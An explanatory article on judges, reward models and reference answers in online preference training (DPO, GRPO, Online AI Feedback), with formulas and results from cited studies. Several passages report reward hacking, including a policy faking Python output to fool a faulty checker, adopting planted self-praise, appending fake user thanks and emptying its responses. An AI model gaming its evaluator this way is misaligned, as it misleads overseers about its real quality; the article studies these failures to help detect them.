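# Online evaluation during preference data collection: judges and reference answers in the training loop

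## What it means to evaluate responses while preferences are being collected

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. Developers then use post-training to shape how it answers people. One of the main materials for post-training is preference data, which records which of two responses to a prompt is better. Preference data suits goals that nobody can write down as a rule. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. A reader can choose between them even though no answer key settles which is better.

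Developers can collect preferences before training and train on the fixed collection (offline feedback), or they can have an evaluator judge the model's new responses during training (online feedback). People read too slowly to keep up with a training run, so the online evaluator is usually a reward model (a model that has learned from preferences to score a response with a single number) or an LLM judge (a language model that scores a response or picks the better of two).

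### One turn of the loop

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. Suppose it receives the prompt "Explain to a six-year-old why the sky is blue". It writes two responses, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random. An evaluator reads both and prefers the one that uses a comparison a child could follow over the one that describes wavelengths. The two responses, labeled with that preference, form a preference pair. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights so that text like the better response becomes slightly more probable and text like the worse one slightly less. The updated policy responds to the next prompt. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks much the same cycle into sampling, scoring, normalizing and updating.

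A reference-free judge evaluates responses from the prompt and the responses alone. A reference-guided judge also uses a reference answer, which is a trusted response to the same prompt written by a person or a stronger model.

Offline collection does not sample new responses for labeling after each update. The labels describe responses written by an older version of the policy or by a different model, and they stay fixed while the policy changes. If the early model rambled, the collection may hold thousands of labels against rambling. A few hundred updates later, the policy may have stopped rambling and begun to invent citations, which none of the labels address. Responses from the current policy, or from a very recent version of it, are called on-policy, and Lambert lists the lack of them among the main explanations for why offline training seems to reach a lower ceiling. Online AI Feedback,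 a 2024 system, keeps the labels current by having a judge label every new pair during training.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares online and offline runs that use the same prompts, loss and settings, and differ only in where the responses come from. Both rely on the same human comparisons, because the online evaluator is a model trained on the offline dataset. Online feedback therefore need not contain any new human judgement. It can come from a model that learned from earlier human judgements and may misjudge new responses.

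### Three meanings of "at each step"

Papers often report that a judge evaluates responses "at each step" of training, and the phrase covers three quite different arrangements.

A step can be a training update, which is one change to the weights. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), the policy generated 256 responses at every update, four to each question, and a checker scored all of them before the weights changed.

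A step can also be a round of collection. Developers take the current policy, gather a batch of labels on its responses, train on the batch, and start again. Human labelling more or less forces this pattern. Lambert describes a typical contract in which a vendor delivers preference labels in weekly batches over six weeks, the early ones mostly for calibration, and mentions that the Llama 2 data collection had 14 stages. Between deliveries the policy goes through many updates on responses it wrote at the start. The number of updates a policy has had since it produced a response is the staleness of that response. It stays near zero when evaluation happens at every update, and climbs through each round when it does not. (Fresh verdicts have a price too, since training may have to wait for them.)

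Finally, a step can be a point inside a single response, such as the end of a line of reasoning or of a paragraph. Process reward models score intermediate reasoning steps, while outcome reward models score only the finished answer. Whether an evaluator scores intermediate steps is independent of how often it runs during training. A developer can judge every finished response at every update without scoring the steps within it, or can score a year-old dataset line by line.

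### Verdicts that train and verdicts that only inform

Developers can use a judge's verdicts to update the model, which is labelling, or only watch them on a chart, which is monitoring. The same judge can do either, so a paper's remark that a judge "evaluated the model throughout training" could mean either.

A developer who sees only the training reward can mistake a failed run for a success, as an experiment by Egashira and colleagues shows. They trained a policy on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can compute the right answer, but used a checker with a planted fault. They also recorded the verdicts of a correct checker, the "oracle reward", without training on them. One planted fault accepted any response that contained the word "python". The policy learned to write Python-looking code followed by a made-up output, and each such response earned full reward. *Checking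 the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, reports that by the correct checker, the policy ended up solving 0.6% of problems in one attempt, against 85.6% after training without a planted fault.

In reward hacking, the training judge's score rises while quality by a trusted standard does not. For this reason, Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers always report a trusted reward beside the training reward. The trusted reward must come from a held-out evaluator, which is a judge, answer key or person whose verdicts never enter training. Once a monitoring judge starts to supply labels, the policy can learn that judge's faults too, and comparing the two rewards loses its value as a check.

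### From a verdict to an update

A judge can evaluate responses pointwise or pairwise. A pointwise judge reads one response and gives it a score, such as 7 out of 10. Two responses with different scores can then form a preference pair. A pairwise judge reads two responses and picks the better one. It doesn't need a consistent scoring scale, but its choice doesn't show whether both responses were good or both were terrible. Comparing every pair also takes more calls to the judge, with eight responses requiring 28 comparisons but only eight pointwise scores.

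Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r)]\big)\big], \quad \text{where } \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of response $y$ under the policy, which has weights $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is its probability under a frozen copy of the model from before this training. $\Delta(y)$ is positive if training has made $y$ more probable and negative if it has made $y$ less probable. The number $\beta$ sets how closely training keeps the policy to the frozen copy, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to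 the range from 0 to 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. The loss falls when the policy raises the probability of the chosen response, relative to the frozen copy, by more than it raises that of the rejected one. DPO adjusts the policy most on pairs that the policy currently ranks opposite to the label. This is sensible when the label is right, but Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *ROPO* that it can amplify the mistake when the label is wrong.

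Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, uses scores. The policy writes $G$ responses to one prompt, and response $i$ with reward $r_i$ receives the advantage

$$A_i = (r_i - m)/s$$

where $m$ is the average of the $G$ rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread (implementations add a tiny constant to $s$ to avoid dividing by zero). If one response in four earns a 1 and the rest earn 0, the winner gets about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update, so a judge that passes everything gives the policy no signal.

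The subscript "ref" can be confusing. It refers to the frozen copy, which papers call the "reference model" even though it has no connection with a reference answer. This model supplies probabilities that keep the policy from drifting, and isn't used to check whether responses are correct. "Starting model" is a safer name. The term "reference-free" is ambiguous for the same reason. Some variants of DPO are called reference-free because they don't use the starting model, while a reference-free judge is one that doesn't use a reference answer.

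### How to tell good feedback from bad

The easiest measure of feedback quality is agreement, which is how often the evaluator gives the same verdict as people or a trusted judge on responses they have already labelled. Developers can measure it in an afternoon, before any training.

Agreement does not distinguish between two errors with different consequences. The evaluator can reject a good response (a false negative), which withholds a reward the policy had earned, or accept a bad one (a false positive), which rewards a response the policy may then learn to repeat. The false-positive rate is the share of bad responses that the evaluator accepts. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, one LLM-based checker that Gupta and Joshi cite produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, while a checker with fixed rules produced no false positives and 10.4% false negatives.

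Developers ultimately want to know whether training on the labels improves the policy, which a held-out evaluator can measure only after training. Measures that don't require training, such as the accuracy of the evaluator that supplies the labels, predict this poorly. In the survey by Gupta and Joshi, a checker far more accurate than the standard one improved the trained policy by just 0.8 points. Accuracy also depends on which model wrote the responses. One reference-free checker correctly rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. That measurement comes from outside a training run, but a judge would face a similar change as the policy improved during training.

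### Noise and bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the score of an LLM judge as a sum of three parts:

$$\text{judge score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

Verdicts contain both noise and bias, and the training algorithm receives only the combined result. Noise varies from one verdict to the next regardless of the response's content. It averages out over many labels, but bias does not, because it depends on some feature of the response, such as its length.

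Start with noise alone. Let response A be truly better than response B, and let the judge pick the right one with probability $q$, whichever of the two it happens to be. Count a label for A as +1 and a label for B as −1. The average label is then

$$q \cdot (+1) + (1-q)\cdot(-1) = 2q - 1$$

The signal is 1 for a perfect judge, 0.8 for a judge with 90% accuracy, 0.5 for one with 75% accuracy, and 0 for one that guesses at random. As long as $q$ is above one half, the average label still favours A.

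The same factor appears in the theory of both training methods. For GRPO with pass-or-fail rewards, Rad and colleagues find that learning depends on $J$, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. When both kinds of error are equally common, $J$ is $q - (1-q)$, or $2q-1$. In their model the policy improves if $J$ is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. For positive $J$, noise changes how fast the policy converges but not what it converges to. In DPO, noise does change the end point, and Liang and colleagues prove that randomly flipped labels move the best solution it can reach towards indifference. Suppose people prefer A in 80% of comparisons and a fifth of the labels are flipped. DPO then aims for 68%, which shrinks the distance from an even split from 30 points to 18, a factor of 0.6, and further training on the same labels will not restore it. *Provably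 Robust DPO* (2024) analyses a version of DPO that corrects for a known rate $\varepsilon$ of flipped labels, and finds that the flips weaken its performance guarantee by a factor of order $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$. This factor is about 1.7 when a fifth of the labels are wrong and 5 when two fifths are.

Experiments mostly support the view that random errors do only mild harm. Gupta and Joshi report one in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from under 5% to 72% on MATH-500 when the researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions. With clean rewards, it reached 76%. But in the same study, a Llama model collapsed at 30% flips, even though $J$ was still well above zero, at 0.4. The formula describes an average, and individual models can do much worse.

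Biased errors affect labels differently from random errors, even when the judges are equally accurate. In an invented set of 100 response pairs, the longer response is better in 50, the shorter one is better in 20, and the two are equally long in 30. One judge makes random errors on a fifth of all pairs. Another always picks the longer response when the lengths differ and judges the remaining pairs perfectly. Both get 80 pairs right. The table shows the number of labels for minus the number against.

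| Labels from | Correct labels | Net push towards the better response | Net push towards the longer response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect judge | 100 | +100 | +30 |
| A judge with random errors | 80 | +60 | +18 |
| A judge with a length bias | 80 | +60 | +70 |

Random errors shrink both pushes by the same factor, 0.6, and don't add a push in any new direction. The length bias more than doubles the push towards long responses, and training can't distinguish this mistake from the rest of the signal. Collecting more labels per pair helps only with random errors. Taking the majority of five independent verdicts raises the random judge's accuracy from 80% to about 94% but leaves the biased judge's accuracy unchanged. Human labels can have the same problem. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that when the raters' condition shifts many labels in one direction, a reward model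 is likely to learn the shift, and a policy trained against that model may then display it.

Wang and colleagues tested how a judge's biases affect training by planting some. They trained a small Qwen model with GRPO against an LLM judge and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as certain words, a certain layout, a phrase of blessing, or self-praise. They also tracked a clean score without the bonus, which they used only for monitoring. In six of eight runs, the policy adopted the planted feature after 68 to 478 training steps, and the clean score fell or stalled while the training score kept rising. Training with the clean judge raised the model's score on a set of health questions from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. In the other two runs the policy never exploited the bonus, probably because it produced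 the feature too rarely to receive the bonus often. A bias in the judge therefore harms training only if the policy comes across it, and nobody can tell from the judge alone whether that will happen.

Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which training with judges of 81% accuracy or less made the policy worse than it was at the start, while training with judges of 92% or more improved it. If an 81% judge's errors were purely random and symmetric, it would still provide 0.62 of the full signal, and the policy should have improved slowly. It is more likely that the less accurate judges were wrong in some consistent way.

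LLM judges commonly show three biases. With position bias, a judge picks a response because it comes first or second in the prompt, which developers can detect by running each pair in both orders. With length bias, a judge scores long responses above short ones of equal quality, and Lambert notes this in models as strong as GPT-4. With self-preference, a judge favours text that resembles its own output, which advantages responses from its own model family.

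## Online AI Feedback: a judge labels every new pair during training

In early 2024, developers who used DPO usually trained on a fixed set of preference pairs, often written by another model. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replaced this set with pairs of the policy's own responses, which an LLM judge labels during training. They named the method Online AI Feedback.

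Developers who train on a fixed dataset often fine-tune the policy on it before DPO begins. This brings the policy's outputs closer to the responses in the dataset at the start, but they still drift away during DPO.

### One pass through the algorithm

The method needs a list of prompts, a starting model that developers have already fine-tuned on good examples, a judge and a loss. It needs no ready-made responses. Training repeats these steps:

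1. Draw a prompt $x$ from the list.
2. Sample two responses from the current policy.
3. Ask the judge which is better. The winner becomes $y_c$ and the loser $y_r$.
4. Compute the loss on this pair and adjust the policy's weights to reduce it.
5. Start again with the adjusted policy.

In the experiments, each update handled a batch of 128.

The judge's prompt defines a good response (for summaries, by coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality), includes both responses, and ends with the words "Preferred Summary=". The researchers read the probabilities the judge assigns to "1" and "2" as the next word, then swap the two responses, run the judge again, and average the results. Suppose the judge gives response A a 70% chance when A comes first and 40% when A comes second. The average is 55%, so A wins, and averaging has cancelled some of the judge's position bias. The loss uses only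 which response won, so a 55% win counts as much as a 95% win.

In online training, the policy's weights affect the loss both directly and through the responses the policy writes. A complete derivative would include the effect on sampling, but estimating it requires more complex reinforcement learning methods. Guo and colleagues leave it out and treat each labelled pair as if it had come from a dataset, so the update is ordinary DPO on a pair the policy has just generated.

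Other losses fit the same loop. Write $h = \Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r)$ for the amount by which training has so far favoured the chosen response over the rejected one. The three losses that Guo and colleagues tried are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta h), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{SLiC}} = \max(0,\ 1 - \beta h)$$

DPO keeps raising $h$, but more weakly as $h$ grows. Identity policy optimization (IPO) moves $h$ toward $1/(2\beta)$, lowering it if it overshoots. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) raises $h$ at constant strength until it reaches $1/\beta$, then stops. With the settings in these experiments, the IPO target was 0.5 and the SLiC stopping point was 500, which a pair of short summaries is unlikely to reach.

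### How the trained policies compared

Guo and colleagues used three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, and giving harmless ones. The policy was the extra-small version (XS) of Google's language model PaLM 2, and the judge was the large version (L). The offline runs used the human preferences that came with each dataset. Three human raters then scored responses from 1 to 5 and picked the best.

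| Task and loss | Online wins | Tie | Offline wins | Quality, online and offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 and 3.46 |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 and 3.44 |
| Harmlessness, DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 and 3.57 |
| Summaries, IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% | 3.84 and 2.93 |
| Summaries, SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% | 3.85 and 3.23 |

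The percentages in the top row exactly match 58 wins, 26 ties and 7 losses in 91 comparisons, so the human samples may have been small. Even at that size, a gap of 58 wins to 7 losses is unlikely to be due to chance.

The online policy wrote noticeably longer responses, and human raters can favor longer responses, as LLM judges do. Guo and colleagues therefore grouped the summaries by length. Human raters still gave the online policy higher scores at equal length, so length can't explain the whole gain.

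The raters also compared summaries from four policies at once. They preferred online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, RLHF 6% and RLAIF 3%, and called the rest ties. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a reward model on human preferences and then uses that model to train the policy. RLAIF does the same with preferences from an LLM, here again PaLM 2-L.

RLHF and RLAIF are also online methods, because they score the policy's new responses during training. But their reward model is trained on older responses and then stays fixed. To test whether the reward model limited these methods, Guo and colleagues ran online DPO with RLAIF's reward model in place of the LLM judge. This policy beat RLAIF but won fewer than 30% of comparisons with the policy trained with the judge. The reward model had been trained on PaLM 2-L's labels, so its scores failed to capture some of the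 large model's judgement.

The comparison with offline DPO is less controlled because both the labeler and the source of the responses differ. The offline policy learned from human labels on other models' responses, while the online policy learned from PaLM 2-L's labels on its own responses. The more tightly controlled experiments by Tang and colleagues are a better guide to where the gain comes from.

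PaLM 2-L agreed with the human labels on about 71% of pairs. If its errors were random, it would have supplied about 0.41 of a perfect judge's signal, yet the policy trained on its labels beat the one trained on human labels. This seems to conflict with the experiment in which judges with 81% accuracy or less made a policy worse. However, that experiment measured accuracy on questions with a right answer, while people disagree about which summary is better, so no judge can agree with all of them.

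### Smaller judges

Guo and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with smaller versions of PaLM 2 as the judge, keeping the policy the same size. Gemini Pro, another Google model, compared the resulting policies with the earlier ones. The table gives the share of comparisons that the online policy won.

| Judge | Against the starting model | Against offline DPO | Against RLAIF | Against RLHF |
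|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 82.3% | 35.8% | 41.3% | 50.4% |
| PaLM 2-S | 86.9% | 46.7% | 52.5% | 63.9% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95.2% | 82.1% | 82.4% | 87.5% |

Training with any of the judges improved on the starting model, even when the judge was no larger than the policy. But with either of the smaller judges, online DPO lost to offline DPO more often than it won, so fresh labels alone were not enough to beat it. Human raters saw smaller differences, scoring the policy trained with the XS judge 3.41, offline DPO 3.46 and RLHF 3.38.

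A judge can also be weaker than the policy it trains. On the helpfulness task, a PaLM 2-S policy trained with the XS judge won 77% of comparisons against its starting model and 59% against offline DPO. With the L judge, those rates were 92% and 89%. Guo and colleagues suggest that a weaker judge can work because choosing between two answers is easier than writing one. But *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports experiments in which a weak judge fitted the policy's responses less and less well as training went on. The paper's own training method did better offline, on responses like those the weak judge had learned from.

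### Changing the policy by changing the judge's prompt

Guo and colleagues trained two more policies on the helpfulness task, changing only the judge's prompt. For one, they added a sentence telling the judge to prefer the shorter response when two are of similar quality. For the other, they rewrote the prompt to ask for the response that is "more helpful and shorter". Responses had averaged about 120 tokens under the original prompt (a token is a word or a piece of one). The average fell to about 90 with the added sentence and about 40 with the rewritten prompt. Nobody collected new preferences for these changes, which under RLHF would have meant relabelling the dataset and retraining the reward model.

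The shorter answers were also worse. Human quality scores went from 4.08 to 3.72 to 3.26, the last barely above the starting model's 3.19.

A less deliberate case occurred in the first experiments, when the policy began adding the user's next turn to its responses, with the user thanking the assistant for being so helpful. Guo and colleagues added a sentence to the judge's prompt saying that such responses do not count as helpful, and the policy stopped producing them.

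The prompt could fix that fault so easily because the judge's preferences determine the labels that train the policy, with no dataset in between for anyone to inspect. Preferences that nobody wrote into the prompt also reach the policy this way. The original prompt didn't ask for long answers, but the policy's answers still grew longer. Showing each pair in both orders helps against position bias but not length bias, because a judge that prefers long answers will choose them in either position.

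### Direct Advantage Regression: scores instead of choices

A judge's choice between two responses doesn't record how much better the winner was. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a pointwise judge, which rates each response from 1 to 10.

They first checked whether a judge's scores or its direct choices agree better with people, using 1,000 human-labelled pairs from each of the same three tasks. They turned scores into choices by taking the response with the higher score. For all ten judge models, scores agreed with people more often than direct choices did on every task with results, but the margin varied widely. On harmlessness, GPT-4 agreed with people on 79% of pairs when it scored and 56% when it chose, while on helpfulness the figures were 73.8% and 73.7%. Ties also complicate the comparison, because the higher-score rule does not settle them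 and dropping them would inflate the agreement rate for scores.

Judges did worse at choosing between two responses partly because the order of the responses affected their choice. On average, they picked the response that people preferred 69.3% of the time when it came second in the prompt and 63.0% when it came first. The gap was most extreme for a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters, which picked the preferred summary 94% of the time when it came second and 28% when it came first. A judge that reads one response at a time can't make this mistake. But these measurements probably understate how well choices worked in Online AI Feedback. He and colleagues averaged the agreement over both orders, so a pair whose verdict flips with the order counts as half wrong. Guo and colleagues averaged the judge's probabilities over both orders before picking a winner, which can recover the right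 label even when the judge strongly favors one position.

In training, the policy writes four responses to each prompt and the judge scores them. The advantage $A$ works as in GRPO, except that the spread comes from the whole batch instead of the four responses. The response then gets the weight

$$w = \min\left(\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)} \exp\left(\frac{A}{\alpha+\beta}\right),\ 20\right)$$

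and training raises its log-probability in proportion to $w$. Here $\pi_t$ is the policy that wrote the response. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ (a different $\beta$ from DPO's) set how closely training keeps the new policy to the starting model and to $\pi_t$. No response gets pushed down, as the rejected one does in DPO. A poor response just receives a weight near zero.

He and colleagues set $\alpha + \beta$ to 0.05, which makes the exponential very steep. Leaving the first factor aside, a response 0.15 standard deviations above the average reaches the cap of 20, while one equally far below gets 0.05. In practice, the formula works much like a filter that keeps the better responses, and most of the small differences in score don't affect the policy.

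The policy was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, and the judge was the 72-billion-parameter version. GPT-4-Turbo compared the best checkpoint (saved copy) from each run with the starting model. The table gives the win rates, with the average number of characters per response in brackets.

| Training method | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO on human choices | 67.2% (160) | 81.3% (275) | 77.9% (115) |
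| Online DPO on the judge's choices | 78.5% (207) | 89.8% (654) | 83.6% (45) |
| Fine-tuning on the top-scored response of four | 98.1% (409) | 88.3% (502) | 84.4% (51) |
| Direct Advantage Regression | 98.3% (250) | 92.7% (362) | 85.8% (51) |

The new method's most convincing result is on helpfulness, where it won more often than online DPO with answers little more than half as long. On summaries, its responses were longer than online DPO's, and GPT-4-Turbo may have rewarded some of the extra length. Fine-tuning on the top-scored response did about as well on summaries, but with much longer responses.

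He and colleagues also report that the online methods trained on scores needed 3 to 5 times fewer labels than those trained on choices. However, the score-based runs also used different algorithms and a learning rate at least twice as high. Either could have reduced the number of labels needed, so we can't attribute the whole saving to the scores.

### What these experiments did not test

Guo and colleagues trained for up to 12,000 updates on summaries. Gemini Pro's ratings of offline DPO fell sharply at around 3,500 updates, while online DPO overtook it after about 4,000 and kept improving. But human raters compared only selected checkpoints, so it is unknown whether they would have seen the same steady improvement. Longer runs, such as the later experiment with reasoning judges, are needed to test whether a policy eventually learns to exploit its judge.

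Both teams used an evaluator separate from the training judge, but that did not guarantee a demanding test. Gemini Pro came from the same company as PaLM 2-L, used nearly the same prompt, and helped to pick the checkpoints that the human raters saw. If both models are biased toward long or confident answers, a policy that learns to score well with PaLM 2-L will also score well with Gemini Pro, even without training on Gemini Pro's verdicts. The human ratings are therefore better evidence, but He and colleagues have none for their trained policies.

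Neither team reports how long its runs took. With 128 pairs per update and two readings per pair, a run of 12,000 updates requires about three million readings by a judge much larger than the policy. Guo and colleagues note that they tested only prompts like those used in training, and mostly with one small policy. Better responses are harder to tell apart, so a stronger policy might gain less.

### The method in 2025 and 2026

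Hugging Face's TRL library for training language models includes an *Online DPO Trainer*, which accepts either a pairwise judge or a reward model. Its documentation credits Guo and colleagues. In March 2026 the trainer was still an experimental feature.

The name now covers more than the original method. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes online DPO as sampling several responses, scoring them with a reward model, and pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest. This version brings back the reward model, which Guo and colleagues had removed and which did worse in their test. It can still beat offline training. In Hugging Face's runs with a reward model, a 6.9-billion-parameter policy won 80% of comparisons with human-written summaries after online DPO and 70% after offline DPO, as judged by GPT-4.

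Other methods studied in 2025 need fresh responses less often. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) studies "semi-online" DPO, which refreshes the model that writes the responses every $s$ updates, so $s = 1$ is fully online. He and colleagues had done something similar, with four updates per batch of labelled responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that frequent calls to a judge add computing and labelling, and describes an option that needs less of both, in which developers generate one batch of on-policy pairs before training and mix it with older data.

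Relying on one judge throughout remains a worry. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), a theoretical analysis of on-policy DPO, warns that repeated training on the same AI annotator's signals can lead to overfitting. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, ran into something worse while studying another question, namely whether it pays to choose carefully which of the policy's pairs the judge should label. (Mostly it didn't. Careful selection gave no consistent advantage over random selection and took 20 times as long per cycle.)

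They trained small policies for 625 steps with judges that ranged from a weak reward model to GPT-5, and measured each policy's win rate and its accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. With the weak reward model as judge and random selection, a Qwen3 policy won 98% of comparisons according to that judge, but its benchmark accuracy fell by 5 points. With GPT-5-mini as judge, accuracy held steady. Another run trained a Gemma policy with a reward model built for safety as judge. The policy's responses shrank until, from step 500 on, all 16 in the sample were empty. Empty responses are harmless, and the reward model still preferred the policy to the starting model in more than 70% of comparisons.

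## Online and offline labels compared: where the gain comes from

Online AI Feedback outperformed offline DPO, but it used both fresh responses and a different labeller, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed to the gain. Other studies keep the source of the labels fixed and vary only the age of the responses.

### Matching two runs by distance

In 2024, Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared online and offline training using a model in place of human judges. They trained this 11-billion-parameter "golden" model on human preferences and treated its labels as the truth. They used it to relabel four datasets: summaries, helpful answers, harmless answers, and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbot responses. The offline policy learned directly from the relabelled pairs. For the online policy, they trained a smaller model to predict the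 golden labels, then used it to judge new responses during training. They scored each policy by the share of 2,048 prompts on which the golden model preferred the policy's response to that of a fixed, strong opponent.

The same number of updates can carry one policy much further from its starting point than another, so Tang and colleagues compared policies that had moved equally far. They measured distance by the KL divergence from the starting model,

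$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

which is the average of $\Delta(y)$, the quantity in the DPO loss, over the policy's own responses. It is zero before training. A value of 5 means that the responses the policy now writes are typically about 150 times more probable than they were at the start.

Win rates first rose with distance and then fell as the policies began to exploit errors in their training signal. At equal distance, the online policy generally won more often. Its best win rate was also higher on every task, with a clear gap for summaries and helpfulness and a smaller one for the other two. Tuning can't explain this, because the offline runs were tuned through a search over learning rates and other settings, while the online runs used a single configuration. However, the online runs also had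 to generate and judge responses, so runs at equal distance did not necessarily use equal resources.

### Five explanations put to the test

On most tasks, an online policy seems to benefit more from training on pairs that match its current state than from seeing a wider range of responses. Tang and colleagues tested this by saving every pair of responses from an online run, which covers all stages of the policy's development, and training a new policy on the saved pairs. In their original order, the pairs reproduced the online run almost exactly, since the new policy started from the same weights and received the same data. Shuffling the pairs kept the range of responses but broke the match with the policy's current state. The shuffled pairs gave little improvement over the ordinary offline dataset, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where they came close to the online result. A small amount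 of shuffling did no harm, which suggests that pairs can be slightly out of date and still be useful.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether offline training does worse because its responses are not good enough. They sampled both responses in every pair from the finished online policy, which had a high win rate, and had the golden model label them. A new policy trained offline on these pairs barely improved on its starting model. Pairs worked better when at least one response came from the starting model. The original dataset was also hard to beat, probably because the starting model had already learned to imitate its responses.

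The third explanation is that offline policies write worse responses because they are worse at telling good responses from bad, but the measurements contradict it. DPO and IPO train a policy to rank pairs, and the policy ranks the response with the larger $\Delta(y)$ higher. Offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly and online policies just under half, yet the online policies wrote better responses. Among the offline runs, ranking accuracy had almost no correlation with win rate.

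IPO, the loss in these experiments, raises the likelihood of one response relative to another, and this contrast might explain why offline training does worse. Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with plain fine-tuning on the better response of each pair. The online policy still did better, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where there was little difference. With fine-tuning, however, the shuffled online pairs did about as well as the online run. The order of the data therefore matters for contrastive losses in particular, and a wide range of responses may be enough for plain fine-tuning.

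Finally, larger policies might not need fresh responses. Tang and colleagues ran their main experiments on policies with 770 million parameters, then repeated them with 3 billion and 11 billion. The gap between online and offline training narrowed slowly as the policies grew, and they could not tell whether it would eventually close. Training on shuffled online pairs caught up with online training faster on two of three tasks. Developers now train much larger policies, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

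### A mistake the fixed dataset never shows

During training, the preferred responses in the dataset became less probable, most of all in the offline runs, which suggests how offline training goes wrong. The loss can fall even when the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one loses probability faster. Because probabilities add up to one, if both become less likely, responses outside the dataset must become more likely.

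Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a policy can answer a health question in only three ways: plainly, with a lot of rambling, or with an invented citation. The fixed dataset contains only pairs in which the plain answer beats the rambling one. The table gives made-up probabilities of each answer for the starting model and for two policies that training might produce.

| Response | Starting model | Policy A | Policy B |
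|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 49% | 88.2% | 36% |
| Rambling | 49% | 9.8% | 4% |
| Invented citation | 2% | 2% | 60% |

Both policies make the plain answer nine times as likely as the rambling one. With $\beta = 1$, the DPO loss on the dataset falls from 0.69 to 0.11 for both, even though policy B invents a citation in most of its answers. Training longer on the same pairs cannot reveal this problem, and neither can relabelling them with a better judge.

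If we sample two new responses from policy B, exactly one contains an invented citation 48% of the time. If the judge detects it and prefers the plain answer, DPO trains on a pair that the policy ranks in the wrong order. The strength of the update is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta h)$, where $h$ is again $\Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r)$. This factor is 0.98 for the new pair and 0.10 for the old one, so the new pair's update is almost ten times as strong.

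*Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, notes that online preference training can expose ranking failures that fixed comparisons hide, but only among responses the policy produces. If policy B never cites a real study, no pair of its own responses can teach it to do so. The judge must also recognize invented citations. If it favors responses with citations, real or not, fresh labels will make the problem worse.

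### What coverage explains

Theorists describe the missing pair as a failure of coverage, which is how well the responses in the data represent those that a policy might write. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, express it through the ratio

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

for a dataset sampled from the starting model. For policy B and the invented citation, the ratio is 30. Global coverage requires this ratio to stay below some limit for every policy and every response. Local coverage requires it only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the starting model. Song and colleagues prove that DPO and similar offline methods need global coverage to be sure of finding the best policy, while local coverage is enough for RLHF with online sampling.

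The difference comes from how each method controls drift. An online method samples from the policy, so it can estimate the KL divergence and penalize it. In the example, the KL divergence is 0.36 for policy A and 1.83 for policy B, so a penalty would be larger for B. Offline DPO uses only the probabilities of the plain and the rambling answer, which don't show this difference.

Estimating the KL divergence takes new responses but no new labels. Song and colleagues used this in Hybrid Preference Optimization, which trains on the fixed pairs with DPO and uses fresh, unlabelled responses to keep the KL divergence low. On summarization, it beat DPO in win rate, as judged by GPT-4, and stayed closer to the starting model. At least part of the advantage of online training therefore comes from sampling responses from the policy during training, even if those responses are never labelled.

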